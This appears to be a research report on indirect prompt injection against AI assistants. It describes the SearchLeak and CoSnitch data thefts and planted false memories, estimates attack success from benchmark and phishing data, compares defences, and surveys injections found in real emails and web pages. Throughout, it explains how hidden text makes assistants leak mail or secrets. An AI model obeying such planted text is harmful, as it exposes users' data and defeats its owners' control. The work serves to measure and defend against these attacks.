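*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that used the same type of link on the business version of Copilot, whose search page covers the employee's email, calendar and the company files they may open in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage services. The attacker's prompt instructed Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's software was supposed to turn such images into harmless text, but it did so only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the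 image. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address on request, which passed the title to the attacker.

The demonstration leaked the title of one email, which contained a security code. Taler's much longer list of possible losses includes salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes. The list is based on what Copilot can search, and the article does not show an attacker taking any of these. A security code is also of limited use because it usually expires within minutes, so the attacker has to request it shortly before the victim clicks, and often needs the victim's password as well.

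Neither Varonis nor Microsoft gives the date the flaw was reported, so we don't know how long the fix took. Microsoft announced in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4 under the public vulnerability number CVE-2026-42824, that it had already fixed the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the number as reserved on April 30, but companies can reserve numbers in advance, so this does not show when Microsoft learned of the flaw.

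CoSnitch, the most recent of the three, again affected Copilot Personal. Varonis found it by asking Copilot why a pre-filled prompt could not run on its own. Copilot named a setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled, and when the researchers added it to a link, the prompt ran as soon as the page loaded. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows that the prompt could search earlier chats and accounts the victim had connected to Copilot, including Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email that contained a password. Copilot could then send out what it found by requesting a web address that included the data.

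The CoSnitch link reaches company data only if employees have connected work accounts to the consumer product, though Varonis presents CoSnitch as a danger to companies. Someone who has connected nothing can lose only old chats and saved memories.

CoSnitch also included a zero-click attack, which did not need the link. When the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made Copilot save a false memory while it wrote the summary. Gemini's rule against using sensitive tools in the same turn was meant to prevent this. The false memory stayed until the victim deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one example, the false memory was that a known software flaw posed no risk, which could mislead someone who relies on Copilot to decide what to repair.

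Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fix about eight months later, on August 18, 2026. Microsoft credits one of its own employees and an outside researcher alongside Varonis in its advisory for CVE-2026-24301. If they found the flaw separately, an attacker could have found it too during those eight months.

### What sets the impact

The damage in these cases ranges from a document about cats in the victim's own chat to live video in the attacker's. Almost all of them took only one click or one reply, so the difference in damage comes from four other factors.

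The damage depends most obviously on what data the assistant can read. Reprompt and SearchLeak both began with one click on a similar link, but Reprompt could reach a person's Copilot history and recent files, while SearchLeak could search everything an employee had permission to open at work. The data must also have a way out, which Rehberger's document about cats lacked. In the Slack AI case, a single key was enough to make the attack serious.

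The damage also depends on what the assistant can do. Rehberger's two Gemini attacks used the same trick about a year apart. The first could only display a document, but the second could change the information Gemini stored about its user, because Google had added a memory feature in the meantime. By the time of the calendar attacks, the trick could also control a smart home and a phone. Each new tool a vendor connects can therefore increase the damage an existing attack does.

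A single "yes" can have consequences for weeks if the attack keeps working after the conversation ends, unlike the one-time theft of an email. A false memory can influence every later answer, and SafeBreach's daily task would have run each evening until the user cancelled it.

Finally, the victim can undo only some kinds of damage. A person can turn off a boiler, put a meeting back in the calendar or delete a false memory, but cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. A victim who reacts quickly can make a stolen password or key useless by changing or cancelling it, but that does not work for a salary list or a video of someone's home. The victim also has to notice the damage before they can undo it. Gemini announced that it had saved a memory, whereas Copilot in the CoSnitch attack returned a normal-looking summary. Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants report each completed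 operation and offer a button to reverse it.

Most of the lasting harm in these cases could be undone, and the irreversible harm was over quickly. An attack whose harm was both lasting and irreversible would be worse, such as a planted memory that made the assistant keep sending out the user's data. Varonis argues that a memory planted in Copilot could do this, but its demonstration only changed Copilot's answers.

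| Case | Data within reach | Operations | Does the effect last? | Can the victim undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini extensions, 2024 | Email and documents, but with no way out | Searching and displaying files | No | Nothing to undo |
| Gemini memory, 2025 | None taken | Saving a memory | Yes, until the user deletes it | Yes |
| Gemini invitations, 2025 | Meeting titles, an email subject line, location, live video | Changing the calendar, controlling home devices, opening apps and web pages | Mostly no, though a deleted event stays deleted | Calendar and devices yes, leaked data and video no |
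| Gemini voice assistant, 2026 | Live video and approximate location | Controlling home devices, opening apps, saving memories, scheduling tasks | Memories and scheduled tasks do | Yes, except for the video and location |
| Reprompt, 2026 | Name, location, recent files, past chats | Fetching web addresses | No, but the theft continues after the tab closes | No |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Work email, calendar and company files | Searching, displaying an image | No | No, though the victim can replace a stolen password |
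| CoSnitch, 2026 | Connected email, calendar and files, past chats | Fetching web addresses, saving memories | The false memory does | The memory yes, leaked data no |

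## How likely is the whole chain to succeed?

In most of the demonstrations so far, the researchers played the victim as well as the attacker, so they knew that somebody would ask the right question and click the right link. An attacker who targets strangers doesn't know this. Five conditions have to hold before the attack does any harm:

1. The planted text reaches the assistant. An email has to get past the mail filter, for example, or a web page has to be one that the assistant will read.
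2. The user makes a request that brings the text into play, such as asking for a summary of unread mail.
3. The model obeys the planted text.
4. The model's output gets past the product's filters, and the interface displays it in a form the user can act on, such as a working link.
5. The user acts.

Let p₁ be the probability of the first condition, p₂ the probability of the second given that the first holds, and so on. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then

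P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

Each number applies only to cases where the earlier steps succeeded, so p₅ is the click rate among people who are already looking at the planted link in an answer they asked for. It may differ a lot from the click rate among everyone who receives a suspicious email.

### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people whose mail program has a built-in assistant. All the numbers in this example are assumptions:

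- Half of the recipients have the email summarised (conditions 1 and 2 together).
- The model obeys and the interface displays the result in 3% of those summaries (conditions 3 and 4 together).
- Of the people who see the link, 10% click it (condition 5).

The assistant then summarises the email for 5,000 people, 150 of them see the planted link, and 15 click.

For one chosen victim, such as a particular finance director, the probability is 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670. If the attacker sends 50 emails and each independently has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁵⁰, or about 7%.

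Because the rates multiply, halving any one of them halves the number of victims. The 3% chance that the assistant obeys the injected instructions and displays the link matters most, because it has the most room to rise and depends most on the attacker's skill and the vendor's defences. It could rise more than thirtyfold, while the share of recipients who have the email summarised can at most double and the click rate can rise at most tenfold.

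The 7% figure assumes that the 50 emails succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Suppose the 3% means that 3 of every 100 attack texts always work on this assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one text 50 times then has only a 3% chance of having chosen a working one, and the overall probability falls to about 2.8%. A mail filter that recognises the sender could also stop all 50 emails at once. But the attacker could subscribe to the same assistant, test many texts in private and send only one that works, which could raise the true probability well above 7%.

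### How often models obey

The AI security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes to measure how often models follow planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the contestant wrote part of something the agent would read next, such as the body of an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one, the user asked for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

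The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts, so contestants did not run out of working attacks.

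These rates may overstate how often a real attack would succeed. The contestants could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which operation they had to trigger, while a real attacker usually lacks this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn.

But the rates also include every failed draft, which an attacker would not send to victims. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. An attacker who had tested a text beforehand might do far better than 0.5% or 3%. But the reruns used the same scenario, and real mailboxes differ, so 50% is probably too high for a mass mailing.

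The attacker may not need to test on the victim's model. The researchers took the 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten only weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

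The 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better. Of the collected attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers added for the reruns, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost all the scenarios required a harmful operation, whereas an attack that relies on a click only needs the model to add a line to its answer. That is probably easier, but the competition did not test it.

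Two benchmarks from later in 2026 found higher rates. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 cases in which the attacker has a legitimate role, such as a buyer in a refund dispute. The planted text corrupts the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. In one case, the buyer submits evidence for a refund of $1,074.99, although the platform's own record allows only $899.99. Without any defence, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average across five models.

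Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time in the competition and 11.1% of the time in Zhang's benchmark. A false claim about a refund is harder to spot than an order to do something else, because it looks like part of the job. Zhang's team had also checked and revised its attacks in advance, and it counted an attack as successful even if the agent did not hide what it had done. A model's obedience rate therefore depends on the kind of attack and on how success is counted.

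*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who has read the victim's earlier conversations with the assistant. This attacker can justify a new request by citing something that really happened, such as a failed bank transfer. The researchers used AgentDojo, an established set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks. On one model, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 20.3% of the time, and attacks that used the conversations succeeded 33.8% of the time. In the office tasks, which are closest to Maria's case, the rates were 12.1% and 21.1%. Across four models, attacks that used the conversations succeeded between 11.2% and 41.1% of the time.

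On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark of single tool calls, knowledge of the conversations raised the success rate from 40.8% to 87.3%. Few attackers can read a stranger's chats, so the lower figures are a better guide to attacks that start with an unsolicited email. Han's team also tested only models from the GLM, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Qwen families, not the models behind the Copilot and Gemini products in the earlier demonstrations.

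Neither benchmark measured the first two conditions. Zhang and colleagues say that an attacker who does not know the user's task cannot ensure that the agent reaches the planted text, so they paired every attack with a task that leads the agent to it. The competition did the same by writing the beginning of each conversation in advance. The assumption that half of all recipients have the email summarised is therefore a guess.

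### How often people click

The best evidence on clicks comes from employers who send their own staff fake phishing emails. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of these tests, using 2023 data on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. Each employee received one fake email a month, and the researchers recorded who clicked the link.

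The click rate depended heavily on the story in the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked when the email was about an Outlook password and 1.9% when it was about a login problem, compared with about 9% for a shared document and 30.8% for a change to the vacation policy. The "Confirm your account" link in Maria's case and the sign-in and security notices in several of the real demonstrations use the kind of story that worked worst on these employees. An attacker who knew this might have the assistant mention a new vacation policy instead.

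Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 192,840 test emails that an American university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked 12.47% of the time. In the campaigns that asked for a user name and password, only 2.99% submitted them. A planted link that leaks data as soon as it opens therefore has a large advantage over one that leads to a fake sign-in page.

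These click rates suggest that the assumed 10% is reasonable for email, but it may be too low for p₅, which applies only to people who are already reading the assistant's answer. The click rates cover everyone who received an email, including people who never opened it. In the campaigns where the university tracked opening, only 35% of recipients opened the email. If the same held for the other campaigns, about a third of those who opened an email clicked.

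The studies also show that clicks are not independent. At the university, employees who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.04% of the time, compared with 9.25% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people rather than to an effect of the first click. The chance that at least one of 50 emails to the same person succeeds is therefore lower than the formula predicts for a careful person and higher for a careless one.

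At the hospital, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months. Each employee received about seven and a half emails, with an average click rate of about 13% per email, so if clicks were independent, about 64% would have clicked at least once. Assuming independence therefore overstates the attacker's chances, but only moderately as long as the stories vary.

Neither employer tested links in an AI assistant's answer. People might trust such a link more than one in an email, because they asked for the answer. But they might click less, because a summary often tells them all they wanted to know.

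The closest study is *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether people notice that an AI agent has been compromised. In the study, 303 people used agents for simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Attackers had already compromised the agents, in many tasks through planted text. Afterwards, participants were asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure. The rate was 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every answer, and 25.0% when the software interrupted participants with an alert about suspicious output.

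The participants were doing invented tasks with none of their own money or data at stake, and some of the changes, such as a biased ranking of CVs, would be hard for anyone to spot. People who don't notice an attack also still need a reason to open a link. Li's results therefore suggest that few people would refuse to click out of suspicion, but do not show how many would click.

### The example with measured rates

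The table recalculates the example with some of these measured rates. Every row keeps the assumption that half of the 10,000 recipients have the email summarised. The competition's rates stand in for both obeying and displaying, which assumes the product has no filters of its own.

| Case | Model obeys and interface displays | Reader clicks | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3% | 10% | 15 |
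| Most resistant model, weakest story | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.45 |
| Least resistant model, strongest story | 8.5% | 30.8% | 131 |
| Text tested beforehand, weakest story | 50% | 1.8% | 45 |
| Text tested beforehand, click rate as originally assumed | 50% | 10% | 250 |

The expected number of victims ranges from less than one to 250, depending mostly on whether the attacker has a text that already works on the assistant. For one chosen victim, a tested text would raise the probability of success per email from 0.0015 to 0.025, and at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 22% of the time. That is a serious risk for a company's finance director, but only if the attacker tests the text beforehand and the product displays the link.

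### What defences change

Mail filters can lower p₁ a great deal. In the hospital study, the hospital had to set its Microsoft mail system to let the fake phishing emails through. In two of the months, it got this setting wrong for one group of employees, and the system quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. An attacker's email would also have to get past the filter, but the attacker can write one that looks harmless, or put the planted text on a web page, which never passes through the mail filter.

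A vendor can also strip hidden text, such as white letters on a white background, before the model reads a document. This stops Maria's attacker as described, but not one who puts the instructions in plain view at the bottom of a long page that nobody reads to the end. None of the benchmarks above measured the effect of stripping.

Several defences are meant to lower p₃. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it apart from the user's request, either by putting markers around the text, inserting a special character between the words, or converting it all into a code the model can read. Microsoft also uses a classifier, Prompt Shields, to detect planted text before the model acts on it, but gives no figures for how well the classifier works in its products. Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences, including the simplest form of Spotlighting, against the same attacks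 and on the same five models. They also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete when there was no attack.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Puts markers around outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text | 10.4% | 98.5% |
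| DRIFT, removal only | Finds planted text and deletes it | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, complete | Also checks each tool call against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows an operation only if the request or trustworthy content supports it | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | Restricts tool calls with rules written for the task | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from and accepts only trusted sources for important ones, such as a recipient | 1.3% | 13.3% |

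CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but the agent could then complete only about one ordinary task in eight. Deleting planted text was the best compromise, cutting successful attacks by about 60% with almost no loss in ordinary task completion. In the example with 15 victims, that would leave about six victims.

Deletion works much better against planted text that states the attacker's goal directly than against false statements about the current situation. It cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4% for the first kind, such as "Issue a refund of $1,074.99", but only from 18.6% to 12.1% for the second, such as a false claim about what refund the platform had authorised. An order to add a link to a summary belongs to the first kind, so deletion should stop many of these attacks. But an attacker could instead write, as a plain statement, that the supplier has moved its delivery schedule to a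 new address. A good summary would include that statement, so the model would not have to disobey anyone to repeat it.

A defence can do well on a benchmark and still fail against attackers who adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier research in which such attackers got past a defence whose designers had reported that no attack succeeded.

Controls on links lower p₄. If the interface never turns an outside address into a link, as in Google's fix for its log summaries, p₄ for a clickable link is zero, and so is the probability of the whole attack. No other defence discussed here can guarantee this whatever the model does. It protects only the output it covers, though, and the attacker can try another route, such as a QR code or an image. Checks that allow links only to known public pages are less strict, and neither Google nor OpenAI has published a measured effect for them in the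 sources described so far.

Another option is to show the full address next to the link, so that the user can judge it before clicking. Recipients of the fake phishing emails could generally see the address by hovering over the link, and many still clicked. Always showing the address should help more, but probably not much with people who do not look at addresses.

Training employees does little to lower p₅. At the hospital, employees who were trained after clicking on a fake email clicked on later ones only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who weren't trained. In the example, that would reduce the victims from 15 to about 12. Confirmation prompts may help more because they interrupt the user at the right moment, but people can approve things they don't understand.

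Narrower permissions mainly reduce the impact, but they can also remove a step the attack needs. David C describes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to what that person would be allowed to do. Under this rule, an assistant summarising a stranger's email could not search Maria's mailbox for a sign-in code, because the stranger could not do so either. It could still write a link to a fake sign-in page. The rule would also block some legitimate work, because an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could not look up the earlier correspondence needed to answer it.

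### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

These defences either make a model less likely to obey planted text or limit what happens next, but none removes the flaw. In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone ever will remove it. He advises developers to rely on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop the attack. He adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

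He also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases and few were protected. It took a decade of break-ins before developers adopted safer defaults, and companies are now adding language models to their products in much the same way.

Willison (2025) objects to the common argument that a defence is worthwhile if it works 99% of the time. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers use them correctly, and he thinks it reasonable to ask the same of a defence against prompt injection. Stopping 99% of SQL injection attacks would not have made databases safe, because attackers could have kept trying until one worked.

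His argument is strongest where an attacker can test texts in private, because the 99% is an average over many texts and the attacker will send one from the 1% that get through. It is weaker for an attack that also needs a click, since the person who sees the link may ignore it. The size of the campaign also matters. In the original example, a defence that stopped 99% of attacks would reduce the expected number of victims from 15 to 0.15, but the attacker could get back to 15 by emailing a million people instead of 10,000. An attacker who wants one particular finance director cannot make up the difference by sending more emails, because a director who receives thousands of strange ones will probably notice.

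## Have such attacks been seen outside research?

Competitions and simulated phishing emails measure how often an attack could work, but not whether anyone has tried one on real users. The evidence from outside the laboratory falls into three grades:

- Planted text: somebody found instructions for an AI in real emails or web pages, but nobody has shown that an assistant obeyed them.
- Observed effect: researchers saw such text change the behaviour of an assistant or a model, but documented no user who came to harm.
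- Confirmed harm: a victim lost data, money or control of an account.

### Planted text in real emails

In October 2026, the email security company Barracuda published research on phishing emails aimed at both the person who receives the message and the AI assistant that may summarise it. Arntz (2026) describes two examples in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes.

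In one case, the recipient saw an email with a password-protected attachment and its password. Attackers like locked files because many mail filters cannot scan their contents. The email also contained hidden instructions meant to influence how an assistant summarised or handled it. Arntz suggests that such instructions could make the assistant call the email legitimate or urgent, so that a person who had ignored it would go back and open the attachment.

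In the other example, a hidden block instructed a summariser to add a false priority action, a change to a supplier's payment details. If this worked on Maria in accounts, her morning summary would list the change among her tasks. Google's fix for log summaries and the checks on links would not help, because the task contains no link. Maria would have to enter the new bank details herself, and her company would probably discover the fraud if it phones suppliers before making such changes. If nobody phoned, the attacker would receive the supplier's next payment.

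*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one campaign that Barracuda analysed but does not give its size. Arntz does not say whether the payment example came from an email someone received, so it is weaker evidence than the campaign. He describes only what the instructions could achieve and reports no assistant that followed them, so both examples count as planted text.

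Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported the same tactic a year earlier, describing attacks with prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. It also advertises the company's email protection. Companies that sell such protection see a lot of real mail, so they are well placed to know what attackers send, but they also benefit when customers worry about it.

On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security, another email security company, identified a fraud campaign with hidden instructions telling AI agents to forward an invoice to accounts payable. It published the details on October 26. Estado de Minas' *VGrid orienta segurança de IA conectada ao e-mail* (2026), which promotes a Brazilian consultancy, summarises the case. The trick makes sense because an invoice forwarded by a colleague looks as if the colleague has already checked it. An agent with permission to send email could forward it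 on its own, whereas Copilot in Outlook would wait for approval. Either way, someone in accounts would still have to pay. The article describes an attempt and reports no payment, so this is also a case of planted text.

Attackers can also hide instructions without using white letters. According to Arntz, Barracuda found instructions hidden using HTML comments, encoded text and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint described another method to IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. An email can contain both plain-text and HTML parts, and the mail program usually displays only the HTML. An attacker can put instructions in the plain-text part, where the recipient usually won't see them but an assistant may read them.

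Arntz cautions that whether text hidden by any of these methods reaches the model depends on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. A tool that passes on only what the recipient would see removes HTML comments without any special defence. Finding an injection in a mailbox therefore doesn't even show that a model has read it.

The hidden text may also target something other than the user's assistant. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection in Email Phishing* (Apostol, 2025) describes an August 2025 phishing campaign that falsely warned Gmail users that their passwords were expiring. The emails also contained hidden text that appeared to instruct the automated tools security teams use to analyse suspicious messages, though Apostol calls it only a possible injection. If this worked, the email would be more likely to escape detection, and the victim would then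 click an ordinary link that no assistant had written.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The best-documented real attempts to influence people's assistants came from ordinary businesses. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites place beside their articles. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries that tried to plant a favourable entry in the assistant's memory, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

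The button is a link that opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt contains a request for the article summary the visitor wanted, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or as the first choice for something like event planning. If the assistant complies, the saved memory can influence its answers weeks later, when the visitor has forgotten the button. The prompt is part of the web address, so the visitor could have read all of it by holding the pointer over the button.

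Companies in finance, health and legal services used such prompts, as did a security vendor. Some put complete marketing copy into the assistant's memory, including product features. This took little skill. Microsoft traced the trend to a free code package called CiteMET and a website that generates the links, both promoted as ways to get a brand cited in AI answers.

Microsoft collected the prompts over 60 days from links in email traffic, so the study missed any button whose link never appeared in an email. The true number of companies is probably much higher. The number of people affected is harder to judge because Microsoft gives no count of clicks or saved memories. The study does include a search query that some of Microsoft's business customers can use to list the employees who clicked.

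The study does contain evidence that the method can work. Microsoft demonstrated it with an invented website, which then appeared in the assistant's stored memories as a trusted source. Microsoft reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported earlier. The buttons therefore belong in the observed-effect grade, though the study gives no success rate.

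The harms described in the study are all hypothetical. In one scenario, a finance chief signs a contract worth millions with a cloud provider because of a planted memory. In another, a small business invests its reserves in cryptocurrency and collapses. A more typical result would be a planted preference for one invoicing tool over another, which most people would never notice.

Still, the study addresses a common doubt about whether these attacks are worthwhile, because businesses planted instructions behind a click even though they had to give their names and wanted to keep their customers. A criminal could use the same free tools to plant instructions like those in the Copilot attacks that Varonis demonstrated. Microsoft found no criminals doing this in its sample, in which every case involved a real company.

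### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Emails are private, but anyone can search public web pages for injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

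Many pages contain such phrases innocently, such as news articles about prompt injection. The researchers therefore grouped the matches and checked them, partly by hand, to see which addressed an automated reader. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 addressed one. They were spread over 9,676 pages on 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. Results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

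Most of these injections are not meant to harm people who use an assistant. In Common Crawl, operators had put about 81% of them on their own sites, and only 220 came from users' comments. Many operators want to keep out bots that copy their pages to train or supply AI systems. The researchers sorted the injections by aim, and some have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
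| Disruption | 8,894 | Print random numbers or other nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include a certain word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
| Data theft | 13 | Reveal the system prompt or hidden secrets |

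Nine of the 13 data-theft injections were meant to extract the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and only four were meant to extract secrets. None of the aims closely matches the thefts from Slack AI or Copilot. The closest to an attack that needs a click is a template that instructs the model to send the user to another website, which appeared 1,262 times but only on one host. The reputation group includes 48 injections that promote job candidates to recruitment software, so David C's example of a CV with a hidden line has real counterparts.

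The search could only find injections that used familiar phrases. It would miss a false statement that a supplier had changed its bank account, or a politely worded request to add a link. The study's finding that 99% of the injections openly try to replace the model's task is also weaker because the researchers searched for wording of that kind. Attackers who write carefully could be more common than these figures suggest. The search also could not find injections in emails or private documents, which Common Crawl does not contain.

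The researchers tested how well injections of this kind work in 5,200 trials, in which 13 models summarised web pages in four formats. The success rate peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. This puts the study in the observed-effect grade, but the effect is small. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with a page. Browsers don't display these headers, and an assistant that reads only the page's text never receives them.

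### Confirmed victims

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, a blog post from May 2026, describes prompt injection as an emerging threat with only a handful of attested victims so far. That figure covers every kind of prompt injection, including zero-click attacks, so the number of confirmed victims of attacks that needed a click can't be higher and may be zero. Darktrace sells protection against email attacks, so it has no obvious reason to understate the number.

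The count probably misses some victims. Suppose an employee changes a supplier's bank details because an assistant's summary listed it as a task, and the money is stolen. The company would report invoice fraud, and the police would look for a forged email. Nobody would learn that an assistant was involved unless an investigator asked why the employee made the change and then found the summary. The same problem arises when someone types a password into a fake sign-in page.

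### What the user has to do

In most of these cases, a person must act before harm occurs, but they often don't have to click on something the assistant wrote.

| Evidence | Grade | The user's act |
|---|---|---|
| Email with a locked attachment, October 2026 | Planted text | Opening the attachment, perhaps on the assistant's advice |
| False task to change payment details, October 2026 | Planted text | Carrying out a step that the assistant recommends |
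| Invoice for accounts payable, October 2026 | Planted text | Approving the forwarded email, if the assistant needs approval, and paying |
| Instructions in the plain-text part of an email | Planted text | Depends on what the assistant can do |
| Gmail password warning, August 2025 | Planted text | Clicking a link in the email itself |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, February 2026 | Observed effect | One click on a pre-filled prompt link |
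| Injections on web pages, April 2026 | Observed effect | Usually none, as most target automated visitors |
| Attested victims, May 2026 | Confirmed harm | Not specified |

The false task is the only case in the table that depends on an assistant-written action in the strict sense, and it contains no link. None of these real examples resembles the link-based thefts that PromptArmor and Rehberger demonstrated, perhaps because link-based thefts are harder to write or leave fewer traces.

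### Statements that nobody exploited a flaw

When software companies fix a flaw, they often say they know of no attacks that used it. Slack said in August 2024 that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and the companies involved reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak, Reprompt or CoSnitch. Such statements are stronger evidence when the company's records would show an attack.

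Slack's records might not reveal the theft of an API key. The theft would appear in them as an employee looking up their own note, which is authorised access, and the request that sends the key out comes from the victim's browser, not from Slack's servers. Slack could have searched public channels for messages like the one PromptArmor planted, but an attacker can delete a message after the theft, and Slack did not explain how it had looked for attacks.

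Microsoft was better placed to detect Reprompt attacks. Copilot itself fetched the attacker's web addresses, so Microsoft's systems handled both the private data and the request that sent it out. The attack also used a recognisable instruction to do everything twice, so Microsoft could have searched for similar prompts if it kept the relevant logs. EchoLeak started with an email, and Microsoft could search the mailboxes it hosts for similar ones, provided that a real attacker's wording resembled the researchers'.

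Another limit is that the search queries in Microsoft's study of the buttons can look back over at most 30 days of raw data. CoSnitch remained open for about eight months after Varonis reported it, and for an unknown time before that. Microsoft may keep its own records for longer than it offers them to customers, but a customer who learned of a flaw like this on the day it was fixed could check only the last few weeks. CoSnitch also affected the consumer version of Copilot, whose users have no security team to look for attacks.

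The queries also depend on knowing what wording to look for. They find links whose prompts contain words like "remember", "trusted" or "cite", which works well for catching marketers, who all use much the same wording. They could miss a Reprompt link, which would not need any of those words because the attacker's server supplied the later questions after the click.

The absence of reported victims is some evidence against large-scale theft. Security companies examine large numbers of emails, and finding the first major theft through an office assistant would bring them publicity and customers. They have even published injections that may never have fooled a model. If criminals had used assistants to steal from thousands of people, investigators would probably have traced some of the stolen accounts or payments to an assistant's answer by now. A theft from one finance director would be much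 easier to miss, because the victim might never suspect the assistant and the vendor's logs might show only that a user asked a question and clicked a link.

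## How do severity ratings treat an attack that needs a click?

Vendors usually have to decide how urgent a flaw is before they know whether anyone has exploited it, so they rate its severity. If the attack needs a click, the rating drops by about one point out of ten on the most common scale and by one grade on Microsoft's own scale. At Google, the researcher who reports such a flaw may get a smaller reward.

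### How CVSS counts the click

The most common severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for security response teams, owns it. Under its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

The base score adds a number for exploitability (how easy the attack is) to a number for impact. Exploitability depends on where the attacker can attack from, whether success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to take part. The last of these, the user-interaction metric, is 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if somebody does. Impact covers confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability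 (whether the system keeps working).

Take a flaw that exposes all of a system's confidential data but changes nothing. The attacker can exploit it over the internet, without an account or special conditions. The impact is

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.

If no user has to act, exploitability is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

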